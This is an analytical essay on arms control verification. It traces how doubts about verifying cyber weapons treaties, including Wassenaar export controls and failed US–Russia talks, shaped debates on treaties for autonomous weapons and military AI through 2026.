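The risk inspections pose to a country can depend more on the country than on the technology. Coe and Vaynman explain why inspections were risky for Iraq in the 1990s, even though nuclear technology has few uses and inspecting it should have been fairly safe. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes, which also protected him from assassination. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam therefore had a reason to keep inspectors out even when there were no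 weapons to find.

Technologies can also change cells. Biotechnology, drones and satellites all moved into the dead zone from cells where arms control was easier. Military drones were easy to recognise until cheap commercial models spread, and Vaynman and Volpe score them as no longer distinguishable by 2006. The timing of a proposal can therefore matter a great deal. Negotiators in 1967 dealt with orbital weapons while these were still easy to recognise, and would have found this harder a decade later. More encouragingly, missiles show that a technology can also become easier to recognise. States might bring this about deliberately by keeping military equipment at separate sites.

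### Export controls on intrusion software

Negotiators have to define cyber weapons before anyone can inspect them. *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports a suggestion that different rules could apply to different parts of a cyber weapon, since some parts are dual-use and others are military by nature. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 control on intrusion software is the closest thing to a practical test of this idea.

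The members controlled the systems and software for creating, operating or delivering the intruding program, and the technology for developing it, but not the program itself. The rule clearly covers a company that sells foreign police a console for managing spyware on suspects' phones. It exempts some ordinary tools, such as the debuggers programmers use to find mistakes.

The part about technology caused trouble because it could cover ordinary security research. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in an American company's product, writes an exploit to prove it is real, and emails the details to the company. The email helps the company repair the product, but it also carries information about developing intrusion software across a border, so the researcher might have needed an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in 2015, security companies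 and researchers objected that it would slow this work. The department withdrew the proposal, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar to ask for changes.

In 2017 the members added exceptions for people who report flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The same exploit can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker but need a licence when a broker sends it to a foreign intelligence service. An official therefore cannot always tell from the code whether an exploit needs a licence, and may have to ask who is sending it to whom, and why.

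A licensing official can ask such questions because the exporter is subject to the official's own government. No foreign inspector has to see the product, so the control largely avoids the problem of disclosure. Vaynman and Volpe note that a state breaks an export control agreement by selling a technology rather than by acquiring it. Their study includes such agreements, so it is a little odd that they record no agreement on cyber weapons. They may have left out Wassenaar because it is not a treaty.

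The United States and Russia both belong to Wassenaar, so they have accepted a common definition of at least some of the tools used in cyberattacks. But the control applies only to exports, so a member can build as many of these tools as it likes for its own armed forces.

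## Whether verification was the real obstacle

People who cite the failure of cyber arms control as a warning often treat three claims as one: that verification was impossible, that governments gave this as their reason for refusing a treaty, and that it was the decisive reason. Any of these could be true without the others. The third implies that the same governments would have signed a treaty if they had been able to detect cheating.

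The claim that verification was impossible is well supported for treaties that would limit stored exploits, because nobody has shown how inspectors could find them all. It is much weaker for a ban on attacks, because the victim has some of the evidence.

The official record gives little support to the claim that governments refused cyber arms treaties because of verification. The American replies to the UN in 1999 and 2004 did not mention it. In 2009 Russia pressed for a treaty like those on chemical weapons, and the United States answered that a treaty was unnecessary, according to GigaLaw's *U.S., Russia Debate Need for Cybersecurity Treaty* (2009), a digest of a New York Times report. In 2017 Christopher Painter, the State Department's cybersecurity coordinator, rejected a proposed "Digital Geneva Convention", objecting in part that it would restrict American options for building partnerships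 against attackers (Weber, *State Dept.'s top cyber official rejects call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*, 2017). Officials may have worried about verification in private, but the people who made the argument in public were mostly scholars and commentators.

It is harder to establish whether verification was decisive, because that depends on what the United States would have done if inspections had worked.

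### Goldsmith's three obstacles

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, named three obstacles to a cybersecurity treaty in *Cybersecurity Treaties*, a 2011 essay for the Hoover Institution. He wrote that countries had clashing interests in how to regulate electronic communications, that the United States would have to accept deep constraints on its own conduct to get anything in return, and that verification problems would be "debilitating". He argued that these obstacles together made a treaty unfeasible, which leaves open whether any one of them would have been enough.

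The year before, Goldsmith had discussed a specific proposal in *The New Vulnerability*, his New Republic review of Clarke and Knake's book. Clarke wanted a treaty that banned cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure but allowed attacks on military targets and every kind of spying. Goldsmith pointed out how well this suited the United States, which depended heavily on insecure civilian networks and whose National Security Agency (NSA) was very good at spying. By Clarke's own account, China saw American civilian infrastructure as an attractive target and had better-protected networks at home. China would therefore have gained little from the treaty while giving up a lot.

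*Can we stop the global cyber arms race?*, an op-ed by Goldsmith (2010), described the restraint that the United States would have to accept. The country had more hijacked computers than almost any other, and attackers around the world used them. The government could have cracked down, but this would have made software or internet access more expensive. American foundations, universities and the federal government also supported activists who attacked censorship systems in Iran and China, and the armed forces and the NSA carried out their own operations. "Even if we could stop all cyberattacks from our soil, we wouldn't want to," Goldsmith wrote. He complained that the government would neither fully acknowledge its offensive activities nor suggest which of them it might trade for concessions.

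Goldsmith's concern about verification was identifying attackers rather than finding stored code. He wrote in the review that even if Washington seriously considered concessions, cooperation would remain unlikely, mainly because tracing an attack was slow and uncertain. Clarke had suggested making each state responsible for every attack from its territory, obliging it to help the victim investigate, and creating an international forensic staff. Goldsmith replied that governments cooperated poorly even on ordinary computer crime. He added that a state answerable for every attack from its soil would have to watch private networks closely, which China could do much more easily than the United States. That last objection is about restraint, because Americans would not want the monitoring that Clarke's remedy would require.

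Clashing interests and American reluctance could probably have prevented a treaty even if compliance had been verifiable. The dispute over censorship was enough to block Russia's drafts as written, and the United States would have had reason to refuse even a narrower treaty as long as it valued its freedom to attack more than protection from other countries' attacks.

Later events are also evidence against the view that attribution was the main problem. Investigators have become much better at identifying attackers since 2010, but the United States has still not proposed a treaty limiting its own cyber weapons. This evidence is modest, because a government may be sure who attacked it without being able to convince others, and stored exploits are as hard to find as before. Goldsmith did not change his mind quickly. *Did the OPM Hack Fix Jack Goldsmith's Anonymity Problem?* (2015), by emptywheel,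 quotes a passage in which he called anonymity "a norm destroyer" and doubted that an agreement with China would be of much use.

### Different interests and hidden capabilities

Adam Segal and Matthew Waxman, both fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw conflicting interests as the main obstacle. In an October 2011 article, quoted in Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?*, they called a comprehensive worldwide treaty "a pipe dream". The United States and European democracies disagreed with China and Russia about whether the laws of war applied to cyberattacks, whether governments could block information from their citizens, and what part private bodies should play in running the internet. Segal and Waxman traced these disagreements to differences in strategy, domestic politics and vulnerability. Better inspections would not have resolved any of them. According to McNeil (2011),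 in *Segal and Waxman on the London Conference on Cyberspace*, they advised Washington to prepare for deep divides and to keep cultivating like-minded countries.

Sofaer, Clark and Diffie were more hopeful in *Cyber Security and International Agreements*, but they too thought agreement impossible where states had irreconcilable policies on privacy, human rights and the political uses of the internet. They also expected many states to refuse limits on activities those states considered essential to national security. They believed agreements could still help on many other subjects, and noted that the United States had for over a decade avoided almost everything except cooperation against crime.

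Michael Glennon, a professor of international law at Tufts University, gave an explanation in which interests and verification are harder to separate. *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* (Glennon, 2013) lists conditions that usually help states cooperate, such as trust, shared values, roughly equal power and an ability to spot and punish cheats. He thought too few of them held in cyberspace, and that the ability to identify an attacker mattered most. Investigators have to find the computer, the person using it and the government or organisation that person worked for. If they cannot, the attacker has no reason to fear punishment.

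Glennon also argued that because states hide their cyber capabilities, none of them can tell whether a limit would lock in an advantage or a disadvantage. He used this to explain the muted response to Russia's 1998 proposal. Even if the United States knew that Russia would obey a cap of 50 exploits, it would want to know whether Russia had 40 or 400 before deciding whether the cap was a good bargain. In 1972, by contrast, each superpower could count the other's silos before it signed.

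Even so, Glennon's forecast depended heavily on what governments wanted. He thought a devastating attack with an obvious culprit, such as a long winter power cut on the American east coast, would put pressure on the United States to lead in making new rules. A series of small attacks with no clear culprit would not, partly because the benefits of having cyber weapons would seem to outweigh the damage. He expected any rules to be weak, because each government would try to permit what it was already doing and restrict what its rivals might do.

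### Doubts about Russia's motives

Ronald Deibert, a Canadian political scientist, thought that Russia wanted to constrain American superiority and feared political mobilisation online. Wanting to constrain a stronger rival does not show that Russia's offer was insincere, since the weaker side in an arms race usually has more to gain from a limit. The fear of mobilisation gives more reason to doubt that Russia mainly wanted arms control. It explains why the drafts covered propaganda and "untruthful" messages, which have little to do with attacks on computers.

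Ford also warned that some governments might promote an attractive treaty for purposes very different from those it appeared to serve. His main example was the proposed treaty to prevent an arms race in outer space, which Russian and Chinese diplomats had advocated for years.

These suspicions are connected to verification. In the same post on Segal and Waxman, the Opinio Juris blogger argued that covert weapons encourage states to negotiate treaties in public while keeping the ability to break them and deny it. The treaty would then bind only the countries that took it seriously. If that is right, a ban that is hard to check makes honest governments less willing to sign and dishonest ones more willing. American officials who distrusted Russia would have asked for stronger verification, and knowing that verification was weak would have given them more reason for distrust. Russian officials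 could have reasoned the same way about the United States, which was running secret cyber operations.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The strongest evidence that states can agree to arms control without verification is the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and storage of a whole class of weapons. It had no inspections because the superpowers distrusted each other too much to agree on them. The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept a large weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

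AlterNet's *Cyber Arms Control Pipedreams* (2015) cites the Soviet case against cyber treaties, in reply to a New York Times editorial that had called for limits on the cyber arms race. It argues that a country relying on a ban without verification may give up its weapons while a rival builds more, and that violations involving malware would be nearly impossible to detect.

Supporters can answer that governments did sign, and that the convention may have done some good. *A Cyber Warfare Convention?*, an Israeli study by Brown and Friedman, compares the number of states that possessed chemical and biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. The largest falls came immediately after the treaties on these weapons opened for signature. Brown and Friedman are cautious about crediting the treaties, because some countries gave up chemical weapons in the years after the biological weapons treaty, before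 any treaty required it.

Brown and Friedman concluded that effective verification is not a "necessary condition" for signing an arms control treaty. They thought it mattered more that governments saw little use for biological weapons. Richard Nixon ordered the American stockpile destroyed in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The weapons were expensive to store safely, depended on wind and sunlight, took a day or two to work, and could infect the side that used them. Cyber weapons, by contrast, were already useful for many purposes and improving fast, which Brown and Friedman considered perhaps the greatest reason why states were unlikely to agree on a cyber convention soon.

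They thought verification would be far harder for cyber weapons than for chemical or biological ones, partly because an offensive cyber centre would look much like an ordinary software company.

Their explanation, that biological weapons had low military value, accounts for American restraint much better than for the Soviet signature. The Soviet Union evidently found the weapons useful enough to make in secret, yet it signed the treaty. The lack of inspections may even have made signing easier.

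David Elliott, a researcher at Stanford, found that the United States had accepted several other promises it could not check. Elliott, in *Weighing the Case For a Convention to Limit Cyberwarfare*, compared five multilateral agreements that prohibit the first use of particular weapons or methods. He judged how quickly a party's armed forces could break each one and how much a breach would matter to American security:

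| Agreement | Cooperative verification | Risk of a sudden breach | Importance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | None | High | Low to medium |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Medium | Medium |
| Convention against environmental warfare | Help with investigating complaints | Low | Low |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Monitoring and challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
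| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | None | High | Low |
| Possible ban on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure | Help with investigating complaints | High | High |

The ratings are Elliott's own, and five treaties are too few to prove a rule. But the ratings suggest that the United States will accept a treaty without verification if violations would not hurt it much. Elliott still thought a limited cyber convention might be worthwhile, because it would set a norm and help countries cooperate against other threats. He was less sure that the United States would want one, since its armed forces considered cyberattack a potentially important addition to their power.

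### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia did eventually get a binding UN treaty on cybercrime, but it does not limit the cyber weapons that governments may build. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), Russia presented a draft to a meeting of security and intelligence chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016, and in 2019 persuaded the General Assembly to call for a convention. The Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. The convention covers crimes such as hacking and fraud, and gives investigators in one country a legal way to obtain electronic evidence from another.

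According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed the UN Cybercrime Convention at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Russia and China signed on the first day, but the United States has not signed.

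The convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 parties, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists only three states that have ratified it, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Russia, which started the convention, has not ratified it. Meduza reported in August 2026 that Russia's parliament would receive it by the end of the year, with reservations.

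The negotiations show that states could still reach some agreement despite their quarrel over information. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but signed a text without them. In June 2026 it tried again, submitting a draft supplementary protocol that would cover extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content (Anjum and Abdalla, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, 2026). The draft would also preserve the criminalisation of other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. It fits Deibert's reading of Russia's motives well. UN members will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol. The European Union wants governments to show first that existing law has gaps.

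American critics have objected to the convention for reasons unrelated to inspecting weapons. The William J. Perry Center's *Cyberlawfare* urges the United States and its allies not to join because the treaty's broad scope and its provisions on secrecy and cross-border cooperation could give legal cover to espionage. Distrust of Russia and China can evidently lead Americans to oppose a treaty even when it does not limit their weapons.

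The cybercrime convention differs from an arms treaty in two ways. It leaves states' own capabilities alone, and its obligations are easier to check. A government can read another country's criminal code, and it knows whether anyone answered its request for evidence. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether arms control failed because states would not give up their weapons or because nobody could check that they had.

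### When verification would have been decisive

A simple calculation helps to separate the two explanations. Let R be the benefit to a state if its rival keeps a treaty, p the chance that the rival will keep it, and G the value of the capability the state gives up. Leaving aside the costs of inspection, the state should sign if

pR > G

Better verification raises p, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat, but even perfect verification cannot raise p above 1. Verification is therefore decisive only if R is greater than G but pR is not.

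Suppose R is 100 and p is 0.3, so an unverified treaty is worth 30. A state that values its own weapons at 10 will sign without inspections, roughly as the United States did with biological weapons it had already renounced. A state that values them at 60 will refuse an unverified treaty but would sign one with perfect verification. A state that values them at 150 will refuse even with perfect verification.

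Nobody has shown that the United States was in the middle position. Clarke thought that limits might serve the country's interests, and Elliott thought it might benefit more than any other from an agreement. But the Pentagon's lawyers had left the question open in 1999, and ten years later Elliott did too, adding that only officials with access to secret information could answer it. Goldsmith saw no sign that the government was seriously considering what it might give up.

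The 1970s talks on anti-satellite weapons left much better evidence, because the Carter administration officially wanted a ban and still concluded in private that one would be very hard to verify. By contrast, the United States rejected Russia's drafts on cyber weapons and did not propose a narrower ban of its own. Goldsmith may well have been right that verification would have stopped a treaty even if governments had settled everything else, but that is a prediction about negotiations that never took place.

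## How the argument reached autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and in 2014 governments held an expert meeting on them at the UN in Geneva. By then Russia had been asking for limits on information weapons for more than 15 years, and a few opponents of the proposed treaty pointed to that history as a warning.

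### What would show influence

Many arguments against AI treaties resemble arguments against cyber treaties, but this is weak evidence that one debate shaped the other. A drone's targeting program and a piece of malware are both software, so people who had never read about cyber arms control could notice that both are hard to inspect. People also suspected rivals of cheating long before computers existed.

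Shared authorship is somewhat better evidence. If someone opposes a cyber treaty and later opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, the earlier work may have influenced the later, though the person may just distrust treaties in general. Explicit citation is strong evidence because the writer gives the cyber case as a reason to expect the same result for AI.

The unverifiability argument is about inspection, so a writer who cites cyber diplomacy only to show that governments have conflicting interests has taken a different argument from the cyber case. If a writer relies on the history of nuclear or biological weapons instead, the cyber case probably had little influence on their argument.

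### From cyber treaties to drones and robots

In 2011 a blogger at Opinio Juris applied Segal and Waxman's claim that a worldwide cybersecurity treaty was a pipe dream to other new military technologies, mainly drones. The blogger expected aviation agreements to cover civilian drones without much trouble, but thought a treaty on drone strikes was far less promising. States had few common interests, a treaty would provide almost no means of enforcement, and violations would be "hard to monitor or prove" because the strikes were often covert. The blogger wanted the United States to develop its own practice and state its principles openly, and warned that technology might change before diplomats finished a treaty.

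This explicit citation is strong evidence that doubts about cyber treaties spread to other weapons. But the post was not about autonomous weapons, and its point about monitoring concerned secret strikes rather than hidden software. A drone strike leaves wreckage and witnesses, and the difficulty is proving who ordered it.

Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, turned to autonomous weapons in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2013 paper with Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University. They opposed a ban and thought it was too early even for a treaty regulating the weapons. They expected limits to have little appeal for the states most likely to build the weapons. They also doubted that governments could agree on a definition, because autonomy would arrive in small steps and it would be hard to say which step made a weapon illegal. For example, a gun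 might first suggest targets to its operator, then fire unless the operator objected, and finally act too quickly for anyone to object.

Anderson and Waxman also objected that a ban might prevent the development of weapons that hit fewer civilians than frightened or angry soldiers do. In a post on the website Lawfare, they called a preemptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous".

Anderson and Waxman addressed compliance in a single sentence of their case against a treaty. They wrote that parties might defect, as with all such treaties, and that this was a particular problem when the underlying technology was dual-use. They did not discuss inspections or cite the failure of cyber arms control. Their precedents were older, including the 1868 ban on some small explosive projectiles, the early rules on submarines and aircraft, and the 1997 landmine treaty. They did mention reports that Pentagon lawyers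 had rejected some proposed cyber weapons, as an example of the national legal reviews they wanted to build on.

Waxman, who wrote on both subjects, is therefore the link to the cyber debate. He seems to have carried over the views that powerful states' interests were too far apart for a treaty and that shared practices should come first. Neither view depends on whether inspectors can examine software.

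### The missing campaign against "killer apps"

Three years later, Anderson (2016) made the comparison with cyber weapons explicit in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* He was puzzled that governments were discussing a treaty on weapons that barely existed but showed little interest in one on cyber weapons, which they were already using. He asked why activists had founded a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but not one to ban "killer apps".

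His article compares the two kinds of weapon point by point:

| | Cyber weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Status in 2016 | In use and spreading quickly | Mostly in the future, apart from defences such as Israel's Iron Dome |
| Where they act | In networks, sometimes with physical effects | Physically, on a particular battlefield |
| Copying | Some can spread by themselves | Somebody has to build each one |
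| Makers | Small teams or even individuals | States with an advanced industrial base |
| Underlying technology | Ordinary civilian computing | Sensors, AI and machinery like those in self-driving cars |
| Tracing an attack | Very difficult | Easier, because the machine is physically present |

Anderson considered the reply that nobody campaigns against cyber weapons because a ban could not work. He answered that the same might well be true of autonomous weapons, because they use the same technology as civilian robots and a state could sign a treaty while secretly continuing to develop them. Governments had learned from real cyber weapons that enforcement would be "essentially unachievable", but they could still discuss autonomous weapons in terms of abstract principles. He urged governments to be as cautious about autonomous weapons as they were about cyber weapons, holding informal talks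 and sharing the results of their legal reviews, and considering a treaty only many years later.

This is the clearest case of the cyber argument being applied to autonomous weapons, because he cited the precedent and drew a lesson from it about enforcement. But his account of the precedent claims more than the record supports, since the American replies to the UN in 1999 and 2004 did not mention verification. He described his explanations as hypotheses, and some had nothing to do with enforcement. For instance, he suspected that many countries supported a treaty on autonomous weapons because they could not build such weapons and wanted to restrain the few that could.

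His comparison also gives reasons to think that autonomous weapons would be easier to control. If only industrial states can make them, and each one is a physical machine, inspectors can visit the factories and count the machines. But an external inspection would not show them the program that decides whether a drone waits for a human order. The cyber precedent is much more relevant to that program than to the rest of the weapon.

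### Writers who relied on other precedents

Other writers of the period had doubts about banning AI weapons that did not come from the experience with cyber. Geist (2016) argued in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the race was well under way, because AI research had long been connected with defence. A ban on autonomous weapons would also miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because they do not select or attack targets. One example might be a program that commanders use to predict whether an enemy is about to attack.

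Geist drew on the history of arms control for other technologies, but the abstract does not mention cyber treaties or claim that verification is impossible. It recommends that AI researchers watch developments in weapons technology and prepare for informal diplomacy, to lay a foundation for later arms control agreements. Geist was pessimistic in 2016 about stopping an arms race, but left room for a treaty.

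In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan used cyber as a historical case, along with nuclear weapons, aerospace and biotechnology. They recommended that the American government study which uses of AI it should try to restrict by treaty, so they evidently did not think the cyber case proved that treaties were hopeless.

Matthijs Maas drew lessons from nuclear weapons in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He argued that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. His main warning was that accidents in complex systems would make promises of human control inadequate.

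The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up, came closer to the unverifiability argument in its final report of 2021. It opposed a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons were hard to define and compliance was hard to verify. It also did not expect Russia or China to keep any promises they made. This reasoning resembles the American case against a cyber treaty, but that does not show that the commissioners took it from there, since distrust of Russia and China could have led to both.

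### A forecast of "insurmountable challenges"

Vaynman and Volpe, who gave the most systematic argument for pessimism, concluded in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expected military AI to fall into the dead zone, where any adequate inspection reveals too much. Military and civilian AI would probably look alike, and any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its source code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But states would also use AI in many other weapons and products, so even a limited look at an algorithm might reveal something about those.

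The two political scientists thought this problem would remain after governments better understood what AI could do. They were more pessimistic than Anderson, who expected that experience with the weapons would eventually make useful rules possible.

Vaynman and Volpe had already placed five technologies in the dead zone, including cyber weapons, so their forecast explicitly rests in part on the cyber case. However, the dead-zone negotiations they examined in most detail were the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons.

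The forecast is also stronger than their evidence. Their study excluded technologies that only support weapons, yet they describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities, which suggests that the study would have excluded much of AI. They also write that they do not claim technology has a "determinative effect on cooperation", which is hard to reconcile with predicting challenges that nobody can overcome.

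Another problem with the argument that AI treaties cannot be verified is that it treats military AI as a single technology. If a treaty required a human to order every shot from an armed drone, inspectors would need to find out what can make the drone fire, which is a much narrower question than what all of its software does. They would not need to decide whether the drone was military or civilian if they could see missiles under its wings.

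### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt had already tried to design an inspection to answer this narrower question in *AI Verification* (2021), a study published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Mittelsteadt began with the reasons inspection looks impossible. Machine learning can produce software that even talented engineers cannot decipher. Nothing on the outside of a weapon shows whether AI is running inside it, and governments guard their algorithms closely. Many experts had concluded that inspectors would need to see all of a weapon's software, since any part they missed might contain a program that secretly controlled the trigger. Few armed forces would allow that much access, and the inspectors might not understand what they saw.

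He answered that a weapon is made up of many subsystems, for tasks such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing, and that each may have its own program. The owner would open some subsystems to inspectors as "verification zones" and keep the rest closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that every closed subsystem contained AI.

The drone's firing mechanism would be in a verification zone. Inspectors would trace every route by which an order to fire could reach it. The drone would pass if orders could come only from a human operator, through parts the inspectors could also examine. It would fail if the closed targeting computer could send an order, even if that computer contained no AI. The owner could therefore keep its targeting software secret, but would have to build the drone so that this software could not fire the weapon by itself.

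This weakens the claim that inspection must expose too much. Unlike an exploit, a drone will still work after a rival has examined its firing mechanism, although the rival might learn something that helps it jam or hijack the operator's link.

The owner can also change the software after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt suggested recording a cryptographic hash of the approved code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, so inspectors could come back and compare fingerprints. He also proposed attaching a device that measures the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs, because an unexpected pattern might mean that someone had changed the program. Separately, inspectors could look for specialised AI chips and trace which parts of the weapon the chips control.

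He offered these methods as ideas for engineers to test, and assumed that a government with enough determination and money could find ways round them.

Even a perfect inspection of this kind could confirm that an operator has to press a button, but not that the operator thinks before pressing it. Anderson and Waxman had warned that people supervising fast weapons might lack the time or information to make a meaningful decision. The inspection would also miss any drones that the owner had not declared. Missile inspectors face this problem too, but a small drone is much easier to hide than a missile.

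Some supporters of a ban would collect evidence after an attack instead. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* describes a proposal for "cryptographic proof of accountable human control", which its author developed with the physicist Jürgen Altmann. For example, an army could record the human order behind each attack and immediately publish a hash of the record. If investigators later asked about the attack, the army could show them the record, and they could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. Inspectors would not need access to the weapon itself. The method alone would not reveal a record that the army had invented before publishing the hash.

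### Choosing limits that others can see

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the nature of AI makes arms control "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances". They had covered the same subject in a report for the American think tank CNAS (2022).

They agreed with the pessimists that a ban on all military AI is unrealistic, and compared such a ban to asking nineteenth-century governments not to use industrial technology in war. But those governments limited some products of industrialisation, including exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft. Between 1868 and 1938, the leading military powers met more than 15 times to discuss arms control.

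Many of the resulting rules failed in war. The pre-war ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could argue that it had technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Submarines were supposed to surface and give warning before they sank a merchant ship, which left them exposed even to lightly armed ships. The negotiators had wrongly predicted how armies and navies would use the weapons, and Lamberth and Scharre think people writing rules for AI could make the same mistake. Verification had little to do with these failures, since gas attacks and sunken ships were obvious.

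The two authors also doubt that states will give up a highly useful weapon, however well others can check compliance. They use this difference in usefulness to explain why chemical weapons have been easier to ban than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering.

On verification, they accept that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. They propose several ways to deal with this. One is to control the chips used to train AI models. The others concern the weapons themselves:

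| What a treaty could limit | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspectors check the code that controls a weapon | The owner can update it when they leave |
| Physical features | A ban on all small armed drones, whatever their software | It also forbids drones under full human control |
| Visible behaviour | Rules for how unmanned ships act near other vessels | It cannot cover hidden uses, such as AI in nuclear command |

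Limiting physical features is the method with the best record, since Cold War treaties restricted missiles rather than the warheads inside them. But states must then give up more than the feature that worried them, so they may be less willing to sign.

Software inspections are weak mainly because the software can be updated afterwards, and monitoring it continuously could create other dangers. Lamberth and Scharre imagine a state that improves its software on the eve of a conflict. The monitoring device sends an alert, and the other parties conclude that the state is breaking the treaty just when they most fear an attack. An alternative is to build the permitted functions into the hardware, so that an update cannot change them.

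Their article calls verification a challenge for "any software-based military capability", and its main argument comes no closer than that to the cyber case. It draws its historical evidence mostly from industrial-age treaties, and the only evidence that the cyber argument influenced it is that the two arguments are similar.

In a 2022 chapter on arms control for AI, Reinhold applied lessons from his earlier work on verifying cyber weapons to the stages of an AI system's life. This approach has an advantage over a single inspection of the finished weapon, because developers may leave evidence at each stage as they collect data, train a model, install it in a weapon and maintain it. The chapter shows that cyber arms control influenced thinking about AI, and not always in a discouraging way.

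### The argument in 2026

The argument that arms control cannot be verified has returned more strongly as AI models have become more capable. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an AI treaty in order to cheat on it. They say American companies would have to obey, because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. They add that China is behind in some areas, so a rule that slowed everybody else would help it catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, published a version of the text on 13 July.

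Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". Their main reason is that one AI model can do very different jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would find the same model in either case. They also argue that inspections and ceilings would not work for computing time, trained models, engineers or electricity.

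This reasoning closely resembles the argument about exploits, but the article cites different precedents: German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Some of the equipment and trained people from that programme later helped countries develop nuclear weapons. The article mentions cyberattacks as something AI can carry out, but it does not cite the failure to agree on a cyber treaty as a precedent.

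Influence is even harder to trace because, according to a footnote, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the middle section after a conversation with one of the authors, and the authors then edited it. That section contains the most detailed passage on verification. A language model learns from a vast number of texts, and its output usually does not show which of them shaped a sentence, so the passage may or may not draw on the cyber literature.

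The historical examples also give limited support to the claim about verification. The article itself notes that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, which better inspections would not have changed. It also recommends strict export controls on chips, although it describes how buyers evade the current ones. If governments can track chips well enough to make those controls work, they could presumably use some of the same methods to check a treaty.

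Other current writers also commonly make the nuclear comparison. A Hoover Institution working paper from June 2026 found little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, and drew its parallels from the late 1950s and early 1960s.

Two studies from a research event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre reach more hopeful conclusions. About 60 people spent two days in April 2026 working with the centre's database of arms control agreements, so the studies are quick analyses.

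Tefera, Kumar and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026) and found that nearly 40 percent had no system of oversight. This is further evidence against the premise that states sign only what they can check. The trend is less encouraging, since states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

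Tefera and colleagues compare military AI to biological weapons. Developers can build both with civilian equipment, and they can adapt a model made for logistics or surveillance to find targets. Tefera and colleagues add that the powers that blocked inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. Ford had used the same precedent in 2010 to argue that verifying a cyber treaty was hopeless. Tefera and colleagues conclude instead that willing states should go ahead without the others, as they did when they banned cluster munitions.

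The negotiators of that ban set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single government could block the result. The treaty attracted 111 states, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them less respectable, but it would leave the leading developers free to build them, as Anderson and Waxman had predicted.

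*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Treaties earned more points for provisions such as deep access for inspectors, or automatic inspections that the host could not delay. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored only 19. The INF Treaty and two treaties on strategic nuclear arms, START I and New START, had the three highest scores, between 54 and 59. All three were between Washington and Moscow.

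This counts against the view that verification cannot work between adversaries, because the most thorough inspections on the list were those that two adversaries demanded of each other. Miars and colleagues attribute this to political symmetry, since both sides had equal reason to insist on strict checks and equal power to obtain them. But the scores are limited evidence. The researchers chose how much weight to give each feature, and a high score means that a treaty allows extensive checks, not that it catches every violation. The three highest-scoring treaties also limited missiles and other large objects.

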